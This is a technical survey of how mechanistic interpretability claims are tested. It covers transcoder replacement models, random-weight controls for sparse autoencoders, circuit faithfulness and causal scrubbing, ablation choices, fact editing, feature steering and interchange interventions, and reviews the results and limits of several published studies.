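The local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on its prompt, but this is no evidence that the network has been understood. The outputs would match even if the transcoder's features never fired, because the error nodes would then supply the entire output of every MLP. Evidence of understanding depends on how much of that output the features supply.

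Freezing attention leaves a second gap. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph correctly traces this to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show how the model selected that word, because the selection happens in the attention pattern, which the local model holds fixed. In simpler models, researchers have found attention heads that attend to the word that followed the previous "Aunt". Similarly, when Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph links the answer "B" to the option labelled B without explaining how the model picked out 1945. Ameisen and colleagues write that in many such cases their graphs are essentially useless.

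### What the error nodes conceal

An error node has arrows going out but none coming in. Anyone tracing an output backwards has to stop there without learning what the missing activation represents or what produced it.

In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, a user asks for malware in oddly spaced and capitalised text, and the model refuses. The graph includes features connected with refusal, but nearly all the nodes on the garbled words are error nodes, so nobody can trace the refusal back to what triggered it in the request. The transcoder probably reconstructs such text badly because it saw little like it in training. Safety investigators would often want to understand strange inputs like this one, and a good average score on ordinary text may be a poor guide to how well the transcoder handles them.

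Researchers use two scores for how much of a graph the error nodes take up. *Completeness* measures how much of the important nodes' input comes from features and tokens instead of errors. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) defines the *replacement score* as the fraction of influence from the input tokens to the output that passes only through non-error nodes. This score is stricter because one error node disqualifies the whole path. If every node gets 80% of its input from non-error nodes, 64% of the influence is free of errors after two steps and 41% after four.

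For one example prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness of 0.80 for the cross-layer transcoder and 0.78 for ordinary transcoders trained separately on each layer. The replacement scores were much further apart, at 0.61 and 0.37. Path length may account for most of this larger gap. On another prompt, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer ones. Raising 0.80 to the power 2.3 gives 0.60, and raising 0.78 to the power 3.7 gives 0.40, both close to the reported scores. The cross-layer transcoder may therefore score higher mainly because its paths have fewer steps, with about the same error at each step.

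Fewer steps are only an advantage if the original network also takes few steps. Suppose a network first gets from "Copenhagen" to "Denmark", and then from "Denmark" to "krone". A cross-layer transcoder can skip the middle step, because a single early Copenhagen feature can add both the Denmark and krone outputs to later layers. The reconstruction would be accurate, but the graph would imply that changing the country halfway through has no effect on the currency. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a small logical model whose true mechanism is known, and finds that common sparsity penalties encourage it. The evidence from real language models is preliminary and comes from a one-week research project. But Ameisen and colleagues had already noticed something similar on a prompt about capitals. Per-layer transcoders showed a seven-step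 chain of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder collapsed into features in the first layer.

They also checked the local model more directly by making the same change to activations in both networks. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

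Better training methods have closed little of the gap so far. *Cross-Layer TopK* lets the number of active features vary between layers within a fixed total. On 100 prompts, this raised the replacement score by 0.04 and completeness by 0.008 compared with choosing the same total number of features layer by layer.

### Controls with random parts

If an interpretability method finds equally convincing features in an untrained network, its scores can't be evidence about what training produced. Heap and colleagues tested this with Pythia, a family of openly available language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, trained sparse autoencoders on the resulting activations, and had a language model write and test explanations of the features.

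In the larger models, features from the random networks scored about as well as features from the trained ones on both explanation and reconstruction. In the smallest, the random networks scored lower. A further control fed in fresh noise for every token, which brought the explanation scores close to chance. Random networks probably score well because they still pass on information about which token they received. A feature that fires only on "Tuesday", for example, is easy to explain and takes no training to produce. Features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens in the trained networks than in the random ones, where they mostly responded to only one or a few.

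A random network doesn't work as a control for loss recovered, as Heap and colleagues note. It predicts text so badly that substituting a reconstruction makes little difference, so there is hardly any loss to recover.

*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, ran a similar comparison on a Pythia model with a billion parameters. Autoencoders from the trained network did much better than those from the random one on most tests for known concepts, but only slightly better on automated explanations. Some of the advantage came from the network itself, since a simple classifier given the raw activations identified the concepts with 94% accuracy in the trained network and 84% in the random one.

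Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the autoencoder. In one version, each dictionary entry's direction was random and never changed. In another, the "soft-frozen" version, training could move each direction only as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or above. On activations from Gemma 2, a small Google model, they obtained these results with one standard type of autoencoder:

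| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Success in editing facts |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen directions | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Fully frozen directions | 0.57 | 0.55 |

The soft-frozen version's features were also nearly as easy to explain as the trained ones (0.88 against 0.90). When the researchers substituted reconstructions into the language model, the loss with the soft-frozen version was close to the loss with fully trained autoencoders of an older design.

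Korznikov and colleagues' claim that their random baselines match trained autoencoders is too strong for reconstruction. The soft-frozen autoencoder leaves 21% of the variance unexplained, compared with 15% for the trained one, and trained autoencoders were significantly better than frozen ones on this measure in all 30 of the paper's comparisons. The soft-frozen directions are also less random than the term "random baseline" suggests, because training can still change them substantially. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to a real feature of the network that is unrelated to that starting point.

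The fully frozen version is a cleaner control, and its scores are clearly lower. Even so, a dictionary of random directions explains 57% of the variance, so the baseline is much higher than zero. A new method that explains 70% beats that baseline by 13 points.

Their experiment with artificial data is harder to dismiss because the true features were known. They generated activations from 3,200 features, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each autoencoder 3,200 dictionary entries and the correct number of active ones. When every feature was equally common, three of the four designs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features; one of these designs recovered only three. The fourth design recovered 99.9% of the features, but only 43% when some were much rarer than others, as they are in language. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations well even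 when its dictionary contains the wrong features.

### A faithful replacement that nobody has read

Even a replacement with the right features is only a list of numbers until someone works out what the features mean. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, tested both the replacement and the explanations of its features. They replaced one MLP in a language model with a transcoder and had an automated system write an explanation of each unit. A language model then read each explanation and the surrounding text, and estimated how active the unit should be. Paulo and Belrose replaced the units' real activations with these estimates, fed them into the rest of the transcoder, and ran the network.

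Using the written explanations raised the loss about as much as setting the transcoder's output to zero, so by the formula they recovered roughly none of the loss. Paulo and Belrose got a similar result with a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream. A transcoder can reproduce an MLP closely even when the available descriptions of its units are too vague to do so, which means the transcoder's score doesn't measure how well anyone understands it. The failure might be partly due to the simulator, but Paulo and Belrose conclude that the explanations need more detail.

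Ameisen and colleagues found similar evidence. Working only from examples of text, they labelled one feature in Haiku's arithmetic "the sum ends in 5". When they tested it on all the two-digit sums, they found that it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which is one of several ways to get a sum ending in 5. Few subjects other than arithmetic can be checked this completely. The team also looked for a feature active on all of twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and found none. Each "say 'during'" feature covered only some of the prompts, and the features became more specific as the transcoder grew. A larger transcoder may therefore reproduce the network better but be harder to summarise. Astral Codex Ten adds that different teams mapping the same model have reported different results.

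People who work with these methods mostly accept the limits and defend a narrower use. Ameisen and colleagues treat an attribution graph as a source of hypotheses, which they then test by changing features in the original network. A graph with many error nodes can still point to a real mechanism. The team found that one feature's influence on another in the graph predicted fairly well how removing the first would affect the second, with a rank correlation of 0.72. Researchers from Anthropic, EleutherAI, Goodfire, Google DeepMind and Decode have since replicated and extended the work, according to Neuronpedia. Korznikov and colleagues call their results a critique of how people evaluate sparse autoencoders, not a verdict on the method. Heap and colleagues acknowledge that an autoencoder trained on a random network might accurately describe the simple things such a network does.

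This is a reasonable defence of the tools, but it implies that loss recovered does not measure how much of a network someone understands. If the graph only supplies hypotheses, the evidence for a mechanism comes from the interventions, and a replacement that recovers 80% of the loss could be as useful as one that recovers 96%.

Some researchers would analyze the model's own neurons instead of replacing them. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that a model's MLP neurons give descriptions as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders, and that about 100 neurons are enough to control whether a model makes its verbs agree with their subjects. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) is subtitled "Many Transcoder Features Are Neurons in Disguise". Ameisen and colleagues had found transcoders substantially better than neurons,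 but their baseline set weakly active neurons to zero, which itself damages the network. An explanation that uses all the original neurons has no reconstruction error and automatically recovers 100% of the loss, so the score can't show whether the explanation is good. That depends on whether people can say what the neurons do, which Nanda and Cammarata disagree about.

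## Isolating a circuit and disturbing everything else

Researchers who think a few parts of a network carry out a behaviour can test this without building a replacement model. They leave those parts alone and overwrite the output of every other part with values that carry no information about the current input. If the network still shows the behaviour, the chosen parts were enough to produce it.

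### Indirect objects in GPT-2 small

The best-known example is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads that move information between tokens.

The measure of the behaviour was the *logit difference*, which is the right name's logit minus the other name's. A logit is the raw score a network gives a token before converting the scores into probabilities. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and a gap of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the other.

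The explanation has three steps: find the names, discard the one that appears twice, and output the one that remains. Duplicate token heads at the second "John" attend back to the first and record its position. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) at the end of the sentence read this position and turn the name mover heads' attention away from both occurrences of "John". The name movers then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. The circuit has 26 heads, including those in four supporting classes.

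To isolate the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every other head with its average over sentences that contain three different names. Every original sentence repeats a name, so an average over those would still have indicated a repetition. They left all the MLPs in place, and the network can't do the task if all the MLPs after the first layer are knocked out. The network they tested therefore consisted of 26 heads and all the MLPs, a good deal more than the circuit they explained.

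They proposed three criteria. In these, *F*(*C*) is the average logit difference when only the circuit *C* is intact, *F*(*M*) is the average logit difference for the whole network *M*, and *C* ∖ *K* is the circuit with a set of heads *K* also knocked out.

| Criterion | Condition | Result for the 26 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | *F*(*C*) is close to *F*(*M*) | 3.10 against 3.56, or 87% |
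| Completeness | *F*(*C* ∖ *K*) is close to *F*(*M* ∖ *K*) for every set *K* of heads in *C* | Gaps of up to 3.09 |
| Minimality | For each head in *C*, there is some *K* such that also removing the head changes *F*(*C* ∖ *K*) | A change of at least 1% of 3.56 for every head |

Completeness matters because networks can have redundant parts. If a network had two identical circuits and needed only one, either would pass the faithfulness test alone, but an explanation that mentioned only one would miss half the mechanism. GPT-2 small has a similar redundancy. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads began copying the name instead. They added eight of these backup heads to the circuit.

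The 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to check every set *K*. Random sets and whole classes of heads gave small gaps. A search that picked heads one at a time to maximize the gap found sets with gaps of up to 3.09, almost the size of the original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not say what the sets had in common. They acknowledge that the circuit fails their completeness test.

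Faithfulness was also a weak guide to which circuit was better. A smaller circuit, without the backup heads and the heads that push against the right answer, differed from the full network's score by only 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the 26-head circuit. Leaving out helpful heads lowers the score and leaving out harmful ones raises it, so the omissions probably offset each other. Random knockouts easily showed that the smaller circuit was incomplete.

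According to the explanation, the network finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, so repeating both names should cause errors. When an extra sentence such as "Mary had a good day" came before the part about the gift, GPT-2 small gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated the subject instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these sentences without knowing the circuit.

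*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) made such criteria more formal, with statistical tests for whether a circuit preserves the behaviour, whether the behaviour is localised there, and whether the circuit is minimal. Shi and colleagues applied the tests to six published circuits. In two of these, they could delete 20% of the edges (connections between components) with little effect on how well the circuit approximated the model.

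### Causal scrubbing

Ablating everything outside a circuit shows which heads are enough for the task, but not what each one does. The 26 heads would score 87% even if the account of their three steps were wrong. Wang and colleagues checked the roles separately, for example by confirming that the name movers' weights copy names.

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by Lawrence Chan and colleagues, tests the roles and the parts together. Suppose a head only reports whether a string has as many opening as closing brackets. Then swapping its output for its output on any other string with the same answer should make no difference. To run the test, researchers draw a graph of the network's computation and a simpler graph of the features it supposedly computes, and match each feature to a part of the network. The algorithm then does the following:

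1. Pick a random reference input.
2. Start at the output. For each part that feeds into it and matches a feature, pick a random input on which that feature has the same value as on the reference input.
3. For the parts that the hypothesis treats as unimportant, use activations from a random input with no restriction.
4. Work backwards in the same way through whatever feeds each important part.
5. Run the network on this mixture of activations and compute the loss against the correct answer for the reference input.

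The average over many reference inputs gives the scrubbed loss. If the hypothesis is right, it should equal the network's normal loss.

Redwood tried this on a real bracket network, a three-layer transformer with two attention heads per layer that classifies strings of up to 40 brackets. According to the hypothesis, two of its heads check that the string starts with an opening bracket and contains equal numbers of each kind. A third head checks that the running depth never falls below zero. (This network works from right to left, so closing brackets add one and opening brackets subtract one.)

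The balanced string "(()())" can serve as the reference. The two counting heads might get their activations from "())(()" and "()())(", which both have three brackets of each kind and start with an opening one. The depth head might get its activation from "))(())", which has too many closing brackets but whose depth never goes below zero when read from right to left. All three donor strings are unbalanced, but if the hypothesis is right, the network should still output "balanced", because each head's activation comes from a string that passes that head's check.

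Redwood's team then added claims about how the heads get their information. On the scale below, 100% is the network's normal loss of 0.0003, and 0% is its loss of 4.30 when the labels are shuffled.

| Hypothesis | Loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Three heads make the checks described | 0.30 | 93% |
| The same, plus how the counting heads get the count | 0.53 | 88% |
| The same three heads, plus how the depth head gets the depth | 0.68 | 84% |
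| All of these claims | 1.22 | 72% |
| For comparison: ignore the string and always give "balanced" a probability of 26% | 0.57 | 87% |

The last row is a constant guess that uses no network. About 26% of the test strings are balanced, so giving every string a 26% chance of being balanced has a loss of 0.57 and beats the full hypothesis by 15 points. That comparison is somewhat unfair because the scrubbed network remains very confident, so each mistake adds a lot to its loss. It still classifies 82% of strings correctly, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced". Even so, the 72% does not measure how much of the network the team understood.

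### How a wrong hypothesis passes

Causal scrubbing favors vague hypotheses. A hypothesis that treats the whole network as a single box that computes the answer scores 100%, because the algorithm then only swaps outputs between strings with the same answer. More specific hypotheses allow more swaps, and each swap can damage the network's performance. Scores are therefore comparable only between hypotheses with similar levels of detail.

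A nearly correct feature can also pass. Redwood's team first supposed that the counting heads compared only the numbers of brackets, and recovered 88%. Adding the check on the first bracket raised this to 93%, but the team couldn't have told from the 88% that a check was missing. If two features always agree on the test data, the method can't distinguish them.

In *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (2023), Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues tried the method on artificial graphs where they knew the right answer. It confirmed true hypotheses and could measure how wrong some false ones were. Other false hypotheses passed because their errors cancelled. Suppose a network has a loss of 0.2 on short strings and 0.6 on long ones, and scrubbing reverses the two. With equal numbers of each, the average is 0.4 before and after scrubbing, so the hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss even though the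 network now behaves differently on every string. Comparing the original and scrubbed outputs for each input would reveal this.

Errors can also cancel within a single input. Redwood Research gives the example of the heads in GPT-2 small that make the right name less likely. They may be useful on other text, where copying a name would be a mistake, but on these sentences they only hurt performance. Scrubbing them out raises a hypothesis's score, which can hide the fact that the hypothesis omits other parts that help. Redwood proposed letting an adversary add detail to a hypothesis wherever this would change the score most.

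The method is more useful for improving a hypothesis than for grading it. Redwood's second example was induction in a two-layer language model. After text of the form "A B … A", an induction head finds the earlier A and raises the probability of B. The textbook account of this mechanism recovered only 35% of the loss. Redwood then revised the hypothesis to let the head match three consecutive tokens instead of one, let more information from the first layer reach it, and treat three first-layer heads separately. The revised hypothesis recovered 86%. Some of that gain was automatic, because a hypothesis that allows information through more routes permits fewer swaps.

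In comments on the post, one person involved in the work said his biggest regret was thinking he knew how to interpret the scores. Another credited the method with convincing the team to give up interpretability research, and doubted that anyone had produced a very faithful explanation of a network larger than a toy model. He suspected that part of the reason few others had adopted the method was that it makes explanations look bad. A more favourable commenter worried that the method set the bar too high for what counts as a circuit. These positions are compatible, because an explanation can identify real parts of a mechanism and still fall well short of reproducing the behaviour.

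### The choice of ablation

Redwood used activations from other inputs because a part may never produce a zero or an average value. The claim under test is usually that the part carries no relevant information about this input, not that the network could work without it. A resampled activation removes that information but is otherwise normal. Wang and colleagues had also found that setting activations to zero gave results too noisy to use.

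Resampling doesn't fully remove the problem. Each activation is normal for the input it came from, but the intact network may never produce those activations together. A circuit can then score well because it still works amid this unusual combination, rather than because it matches the original mechanism. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders showed in 2024 that the choice of ablation changes faithfulness scores. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026), Geng, Zhang and colleagues asked whether that choice can also lead researchers to choose the wrong circuit.

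They compared pairs of circuits with the same number of components. The faithfulness score was the negative Kullback–Leibler divergence between the outputs of the intact network and the isolated circuit, averaged over 100 prompts. On 100 other prompts, they measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the intact network, whether or not that answer was correct. For one task, they counted valid answers instead. This second measurement always used resampling, with activations from three donor prompts each time. A pair was *misranked* if the circuit with the better faithfulness score agreed with the network less often.

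Geng and colleagues first made the circuits by swapping components in and out of known ones, so that a search method couldn't have caused the results. They used four tasks in pretrained language models, including identifying indirect objects, and ten small networks with known built-in mechanisms. Misranking occurred in all fourteen cases. In the pretrained models, it affected 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs of edited circuits under resampling. On a task that requires completing a range of years with a later year, the rate rose from 4.4% to 53.4%, slightly worse than choosing at random, when the faithfulness score used zeros instead of resampling. The preferred circuit in these misranked pairs was worse by 26 percentage points on average.

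Replacing activations with zeros sometimes works better than replacing them with averages, though. When Geng and colleagues compared the published indirect-object circuit with edited versions of it, the score misranked 33.9% of pairs when they used averages and only 3.9% when they used zeros.

They then ran four automated methods for finding circuits. EAP and EAP-IG estimate the effect of each connection from gradients, ACDC removes connections and measures the effect, and Edge-SP trains a mask that selects which connections to keep. The table gives the share of misranked pairs on the four language-model tasks. The figures in brackets are the average loss of agreement in those pairs, in percentage points.

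| Search method | Resampling | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.8) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

The range of 13.2% to 24.4% in the resampling column is less alarming than it looks. With 100 prompts and three donors, one percentage point is three answers out of 300 on a task with one answer per prompt. Most of these pairs were close to tied, and because the two measurements used different prompts, some reversals would happen by chance. Kullback–Leibler divergence also covers the whole output distribution, so a circuit can reasonably rank higher on it while getting slightly fewer top answers right. The results with zeros are harder to explain this way. Among the edited circuits for the language-model tasks, 65%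 of the misranked pairs under zeros differed by at least five points, compared with 12% under resampling.

Geng and colleagues also tried two other scoring formulas, but they didn't help much. Under resampling, the difference in logits misranked 16.4% of the language-model pairs and the difference in probabilities misranked 17.6%, compared with 18.0% for the original score.

To test whether the altered surroundings caused the misrankings, they selected 100 pairs of circuits that differed by at least half a point and that the faithfulness score misranked on both sets of prompts. For each pair, they left the circuits unchanged and restored the intact network's signals on some of the connections outside them. They tried up to 50 random selections of connections, restoring between 5% and 80% of the groups. In 96 of the 100 cases, at least one selection made the score rank the better circuit higher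 on both sets of prompts. Restoring about 5% was enough in 60 cases.

This is good evidence that the replaced signals contributed to those misrankings, but weaker evidence that they are the main cause of misranking in general, because each case needed only one success in up to 50 attempts. To judge the 96, we would want to know how often the same search turns a correct ranking into a wrong one. Restored signals may also give a circuit information it could not compute itself, so Geng and colleagues offer restoration as a diagnosis rather than a new score. They add that a circuit can match the network's answers without using the network's mechanism, so even their measure of which circuit is better covers only behaviour.

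Meeting a single criterion can establish little about a circuit. One of their reference circuits, the published one for completing Python documentation, passed the minimality test of Shi and colleagues, but in the resampling test it gave the same answer as the intact network only 34% of the time, compared with 99% for the indirect-object circuit.

### Training for small circuits

Even a circuit that passes the test may be too large to understand. The version of the indirect-object circuit that Geng and colleagues tested has 963 connections. One response is weight-sparse training, which aims to produce networks with small circuits. Gao and others at OpenAI trained weight-sparse transformers in November 2025. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) classes this training among the methods that build interpretability in from the start.

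In a weight-sparse network, most weights are zero, so each unit receives input from only a few others. Tracing an output back three steps can involve a billion paths if every unit has 1,000 inputs, but at most 125 if every unit has five.

A dense network can represent everything that a sparse network of the same shape can, and much more. A fair comparison of circuit sizes would therefore use sparse and dense networks with equal loss, since a weaker network might have smaller circuits just because it does less.

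A small circuit in a sparse network explains only that network. An ordinary network trained on the same text might solve the task with a different algorithm, though the sparse circuit would still be a useful hypothesis about it. To test that hypothesis, researchers would have to find matching activations in the ordinary network and check whether changing them has the effects the sparse circuit predicts.

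## Changing the network on purpose

Someone who understands a mechanism should be able to predict what effect a change to the network will have and what will stay the same. The philosopher James Woodward built an account of explanation on this idea in *Making Things Happen* (2003). He holds that an explanation answers questions about what would have happened if things had been different, and that a deeper explanation answers more of them. A falling barometer predicts a storm but doesn't explain it, because pushing the needle down wouldn't cause a storm.

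To test whether X affects Y, Woodward requires an intervention that changes X and can affect Y only through X. A drug trial that also changed the patients' diet would not show what the drug did. Neural networks suit such tests in one respect, because a researcher can set any activation to any value. It is much harder to be sure that the activation represents X and nothing else.

Suppose researchers alter a language model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They can score the intended effect by asking where the tower is, in several wordings. They can score side effects by asking about the Louvre, which the model should still place in Paris. They can also score whether their explanation predicted both results, provided they wrote the predictions down before making the change. Most of the studies below report the intended effect and some side effects, but few report whether the explanation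 predicted them.

### Editing facts

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, first tried to find where a model stores a fact. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and records the activations. It then repeats the run with noise added to the words "Space Needle", so that the model no longer predicts "Seattle", and restores one recorded activation at a time to measure how much the probability of "Seattle" recovers. In GPT-2 XL, restoring middle-layer activations at the last token of the subject had a large effect, and the MLPs there seemed to account for most of this effect.

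They then edited one of those MLPs. They treated its output matrix *W* as a memory that turns a key vector *k*, standing for the subject, into a value vector, standing for what the model recalls about it. The edited matrix is

*W*′ = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*)*u*ᵀ

where *v* is a new value that makes the model answer "Rome". The vector *u* satisfies *u*ᵀ*k* = 1, so *W*′*k* = *v* exactly. The method also chooses *u* so that its product with other common keys is small, which should leave other facts alone. Gradient descent finds *v*, so the edit relies partly on an optimiser and not just on the account of where the fact is.

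Meng and colleagues tested thousands of such edits, each replacing a true fact with a false one:

| GPT-2 XL | Prefers the new answer | Prefers it when the prompt is reworded | Prefers the true answer for related subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Edited matrix | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |

Fine-tuning and the edit were equally good at producing the intended effect. Their results differ in the last column because fine-tuning also spread the false answer to many related subjects.

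The edits did less well on the implications of the new fact. If the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, it is also in Italy, and the nearest river is no longer the Seine. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested implications of this kind and found that editing methods often missed them. Stating the new fact in the prompt instead of editing the model scored best. The editing failures count against the belief that the edit changed the model's one record of the tower's location, because the implications would then be expected to follow.

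Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) made a more direct challenge in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* If causal tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work best where tracing shows a large effect. They edited facts at different layers of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and compared each edit's success with the tracing result for that fact and layer. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. In other versions of the editing task, tracing added at most a few percentage points.

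A successful edit is weak evidence that the explanation behind it was right. Suppose an edit succeeds 99% of the time at the layer that holds the fact and 95% of the time at a layer that doesn't. Someone who was 50% confident that the edited layer holds the fact should be only 51% confident after seeing the edit succeed. Edits can succeed in the wrong place because every layer adds to the same residual stream. A layer that normally contributes nothing about the Eiffel Tower can still be edited to add "Rome" whenever the tower is mentioned.

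Zihao Wang and Victor Veitch made the same point in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025). They searched for the best edits for making a model more truthful, and found that editing randomly chosen attention heads could work as well as editing the heads a localisation method had picked.

Despite these results, causal tracing may correctly identify which activations carry a fact during a run, which is a different question from which weights are easiest to change. The location may also matter more on harder tests. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) edited the components that look facts up. These edits held up better than edits elsewhere when the format of the question changed or when someone tried to retrain the old facts into the model. That difference is better evidence for a location than a successful edit alone.

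### Steering with features

Researchers can also leave the weights alone and change activations while the model runs. For *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on Claude 3 Sonnet and found a feature that activated on mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. When they held the feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations and, when asked about its physical form, answered that it was the bridge. In May 2024 Anthropic put a version of the model with this feature amplified online for about a day, under the name Golden Gate Claude.

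The label "Golden Gate Bridge" predicted that the model would mention the bridge more often. It is much less clear that anyone could have predicted from the label that the model would claim to be a bridge, and the demonstration had no way to score such surprises.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering methods on hundreds of concepts in two Gemma 2 models. A language model rated each steered reply separately from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept, followed the user's instruction, and was fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any rating is zero, so a model steered toward bridges would score zero for a reply that only repeated "bridge".

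Sparse autoencoder features averaged about 0.17. A much simpler method did better, at about 0.24. It subtracts the average activation on text without the concept from the average on text that contains the concept, then adds the difference to the model's activations. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 0.89.

Prompting requires no knowledge of the network's internals, so a high score on this benchmark is no evidence of understanding. A low score is more informative, because the concepts came from existing labels for the autoencoder's features, and someone who trusted those labels would have predicted that turning up a feature would put its concept into the text.

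Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) replied in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*. They distinguish features that respond to a concept in the input from features that push the model to write about it, and report that few features do both. After they removed features that had little effect on the output, steering scores rose two- to threefold and came close to those of methods trained on labelled examples. This result supports the autoencoders more than it supports the feature labels. A label written from the passages that activate a feature can accurately describe what activates it without predicting what happens when somebody increases its activation.

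### Swapping activations between runs

An *interchange intervention* tests a precise prediction about the network's output, whereas steering predictions are usually vague ("more about bridges"). Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) introduced the method to neural networks in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*. Researchers write down an algorithm and match each of its variables to some part of the network. They run the network on two inputs, copy the values of the part that matches one variable from the second run into the first, and let the first run finish. They make the same swap in the algorithm. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. If it is 100% for every variable and every pair of inputs, the algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network.

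The bracket network shows what this adds to comparing outputs. Suppose a researcher thinks that some activation holds the running depth after four brackets. At that point the depth is 0 in "()()))()()" and 2 in "((()((((((", and both strings are unbalanced. If the researcher copies the activation from the second run into the first, the next two brackets should bring the depth from 2 to 0, and it should end at 0. The network should then answer "balanced", which it should not do for either string without the swap. Causal scrubbing mostly makes swaps that should change nothing, whereas this one should produce a particular new answer, which a wrong explanation is less likely to predict by luck.

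Networks rarely store a variable in one neuron, so Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) developed *distributed alignment search*, which uses gradient descent to find a set of directions in activation space for which the swaps have the predicted effects. The search is guided by the same measure that the researchers then report as the result, so it may create the mechanism it was supposed to find.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can happen. Its simplest example is a network with three hidden units. For an input *x*, the units have activations (*x*, 0, *x*), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third, so it equals *x*. The first unit tracks the input but doesn't affect the output. The second is always zero, though changing it would change the output, so the third unit alone carries the input to the output.

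We can now swap along the direction that combines the first two units equally, from a run with *x* = 5 into a run with *x* = 1. The activations in the two runs are (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1). The swap adds 2 to each of the first two units, giving (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as in the *x* = 5 run. The swap works perfectly even though it doesn't change the third unit, which normally carries the input to the output. The information about *x* came from the first unit, which has no effect on the output, and reached the output through the second unit, which is normally inactive.

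Makelov and colleagues found similar cases in how GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects and in factual recall. They also showed that Meng and colleagues' single-matrix edits can work this way, which would help explain why edits succeed at layers where tracing finds little.

In a reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected to the word "illusion". They showed that explanations most people would accept can also fit Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion, because real representations often include a component with no effect downstream. They attributed the practical cases to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the search. Even if they are right about the definition, the three-unit example still holds, and it suggests a simple check of whether the swap pushes any unit to a value it doesn't take in ordinary runs.

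Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) raised a more general problem in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. Distributed alignment search allows only rotations of activation space. If researchers may use any function to match variables to activations, they can match almost any algorithm to almost any network under fairly mild assumptions, mainly that different inputs produce different activations. The matching function can then identify the input from the activation, compute the algorithm's variable itself, and after each swap choose an activation that makes the rest of the network give the required output. Using such functions, Sutter and colleagues reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on an indirect object identification task, even in language models with random weights, which can't do the task.

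Hilary Putnam raised this worry in *Representation and Reality* (1988), where he argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton if the rules for matching the object's states to the automaton's are loose enough. The usual answer is to restrict the matching. Researchers who allow only linear functions avoid the trivial result, but they assume that the network represents things linearly and may miss a mechanism that uses nonlinear representations. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose which functions to allow.

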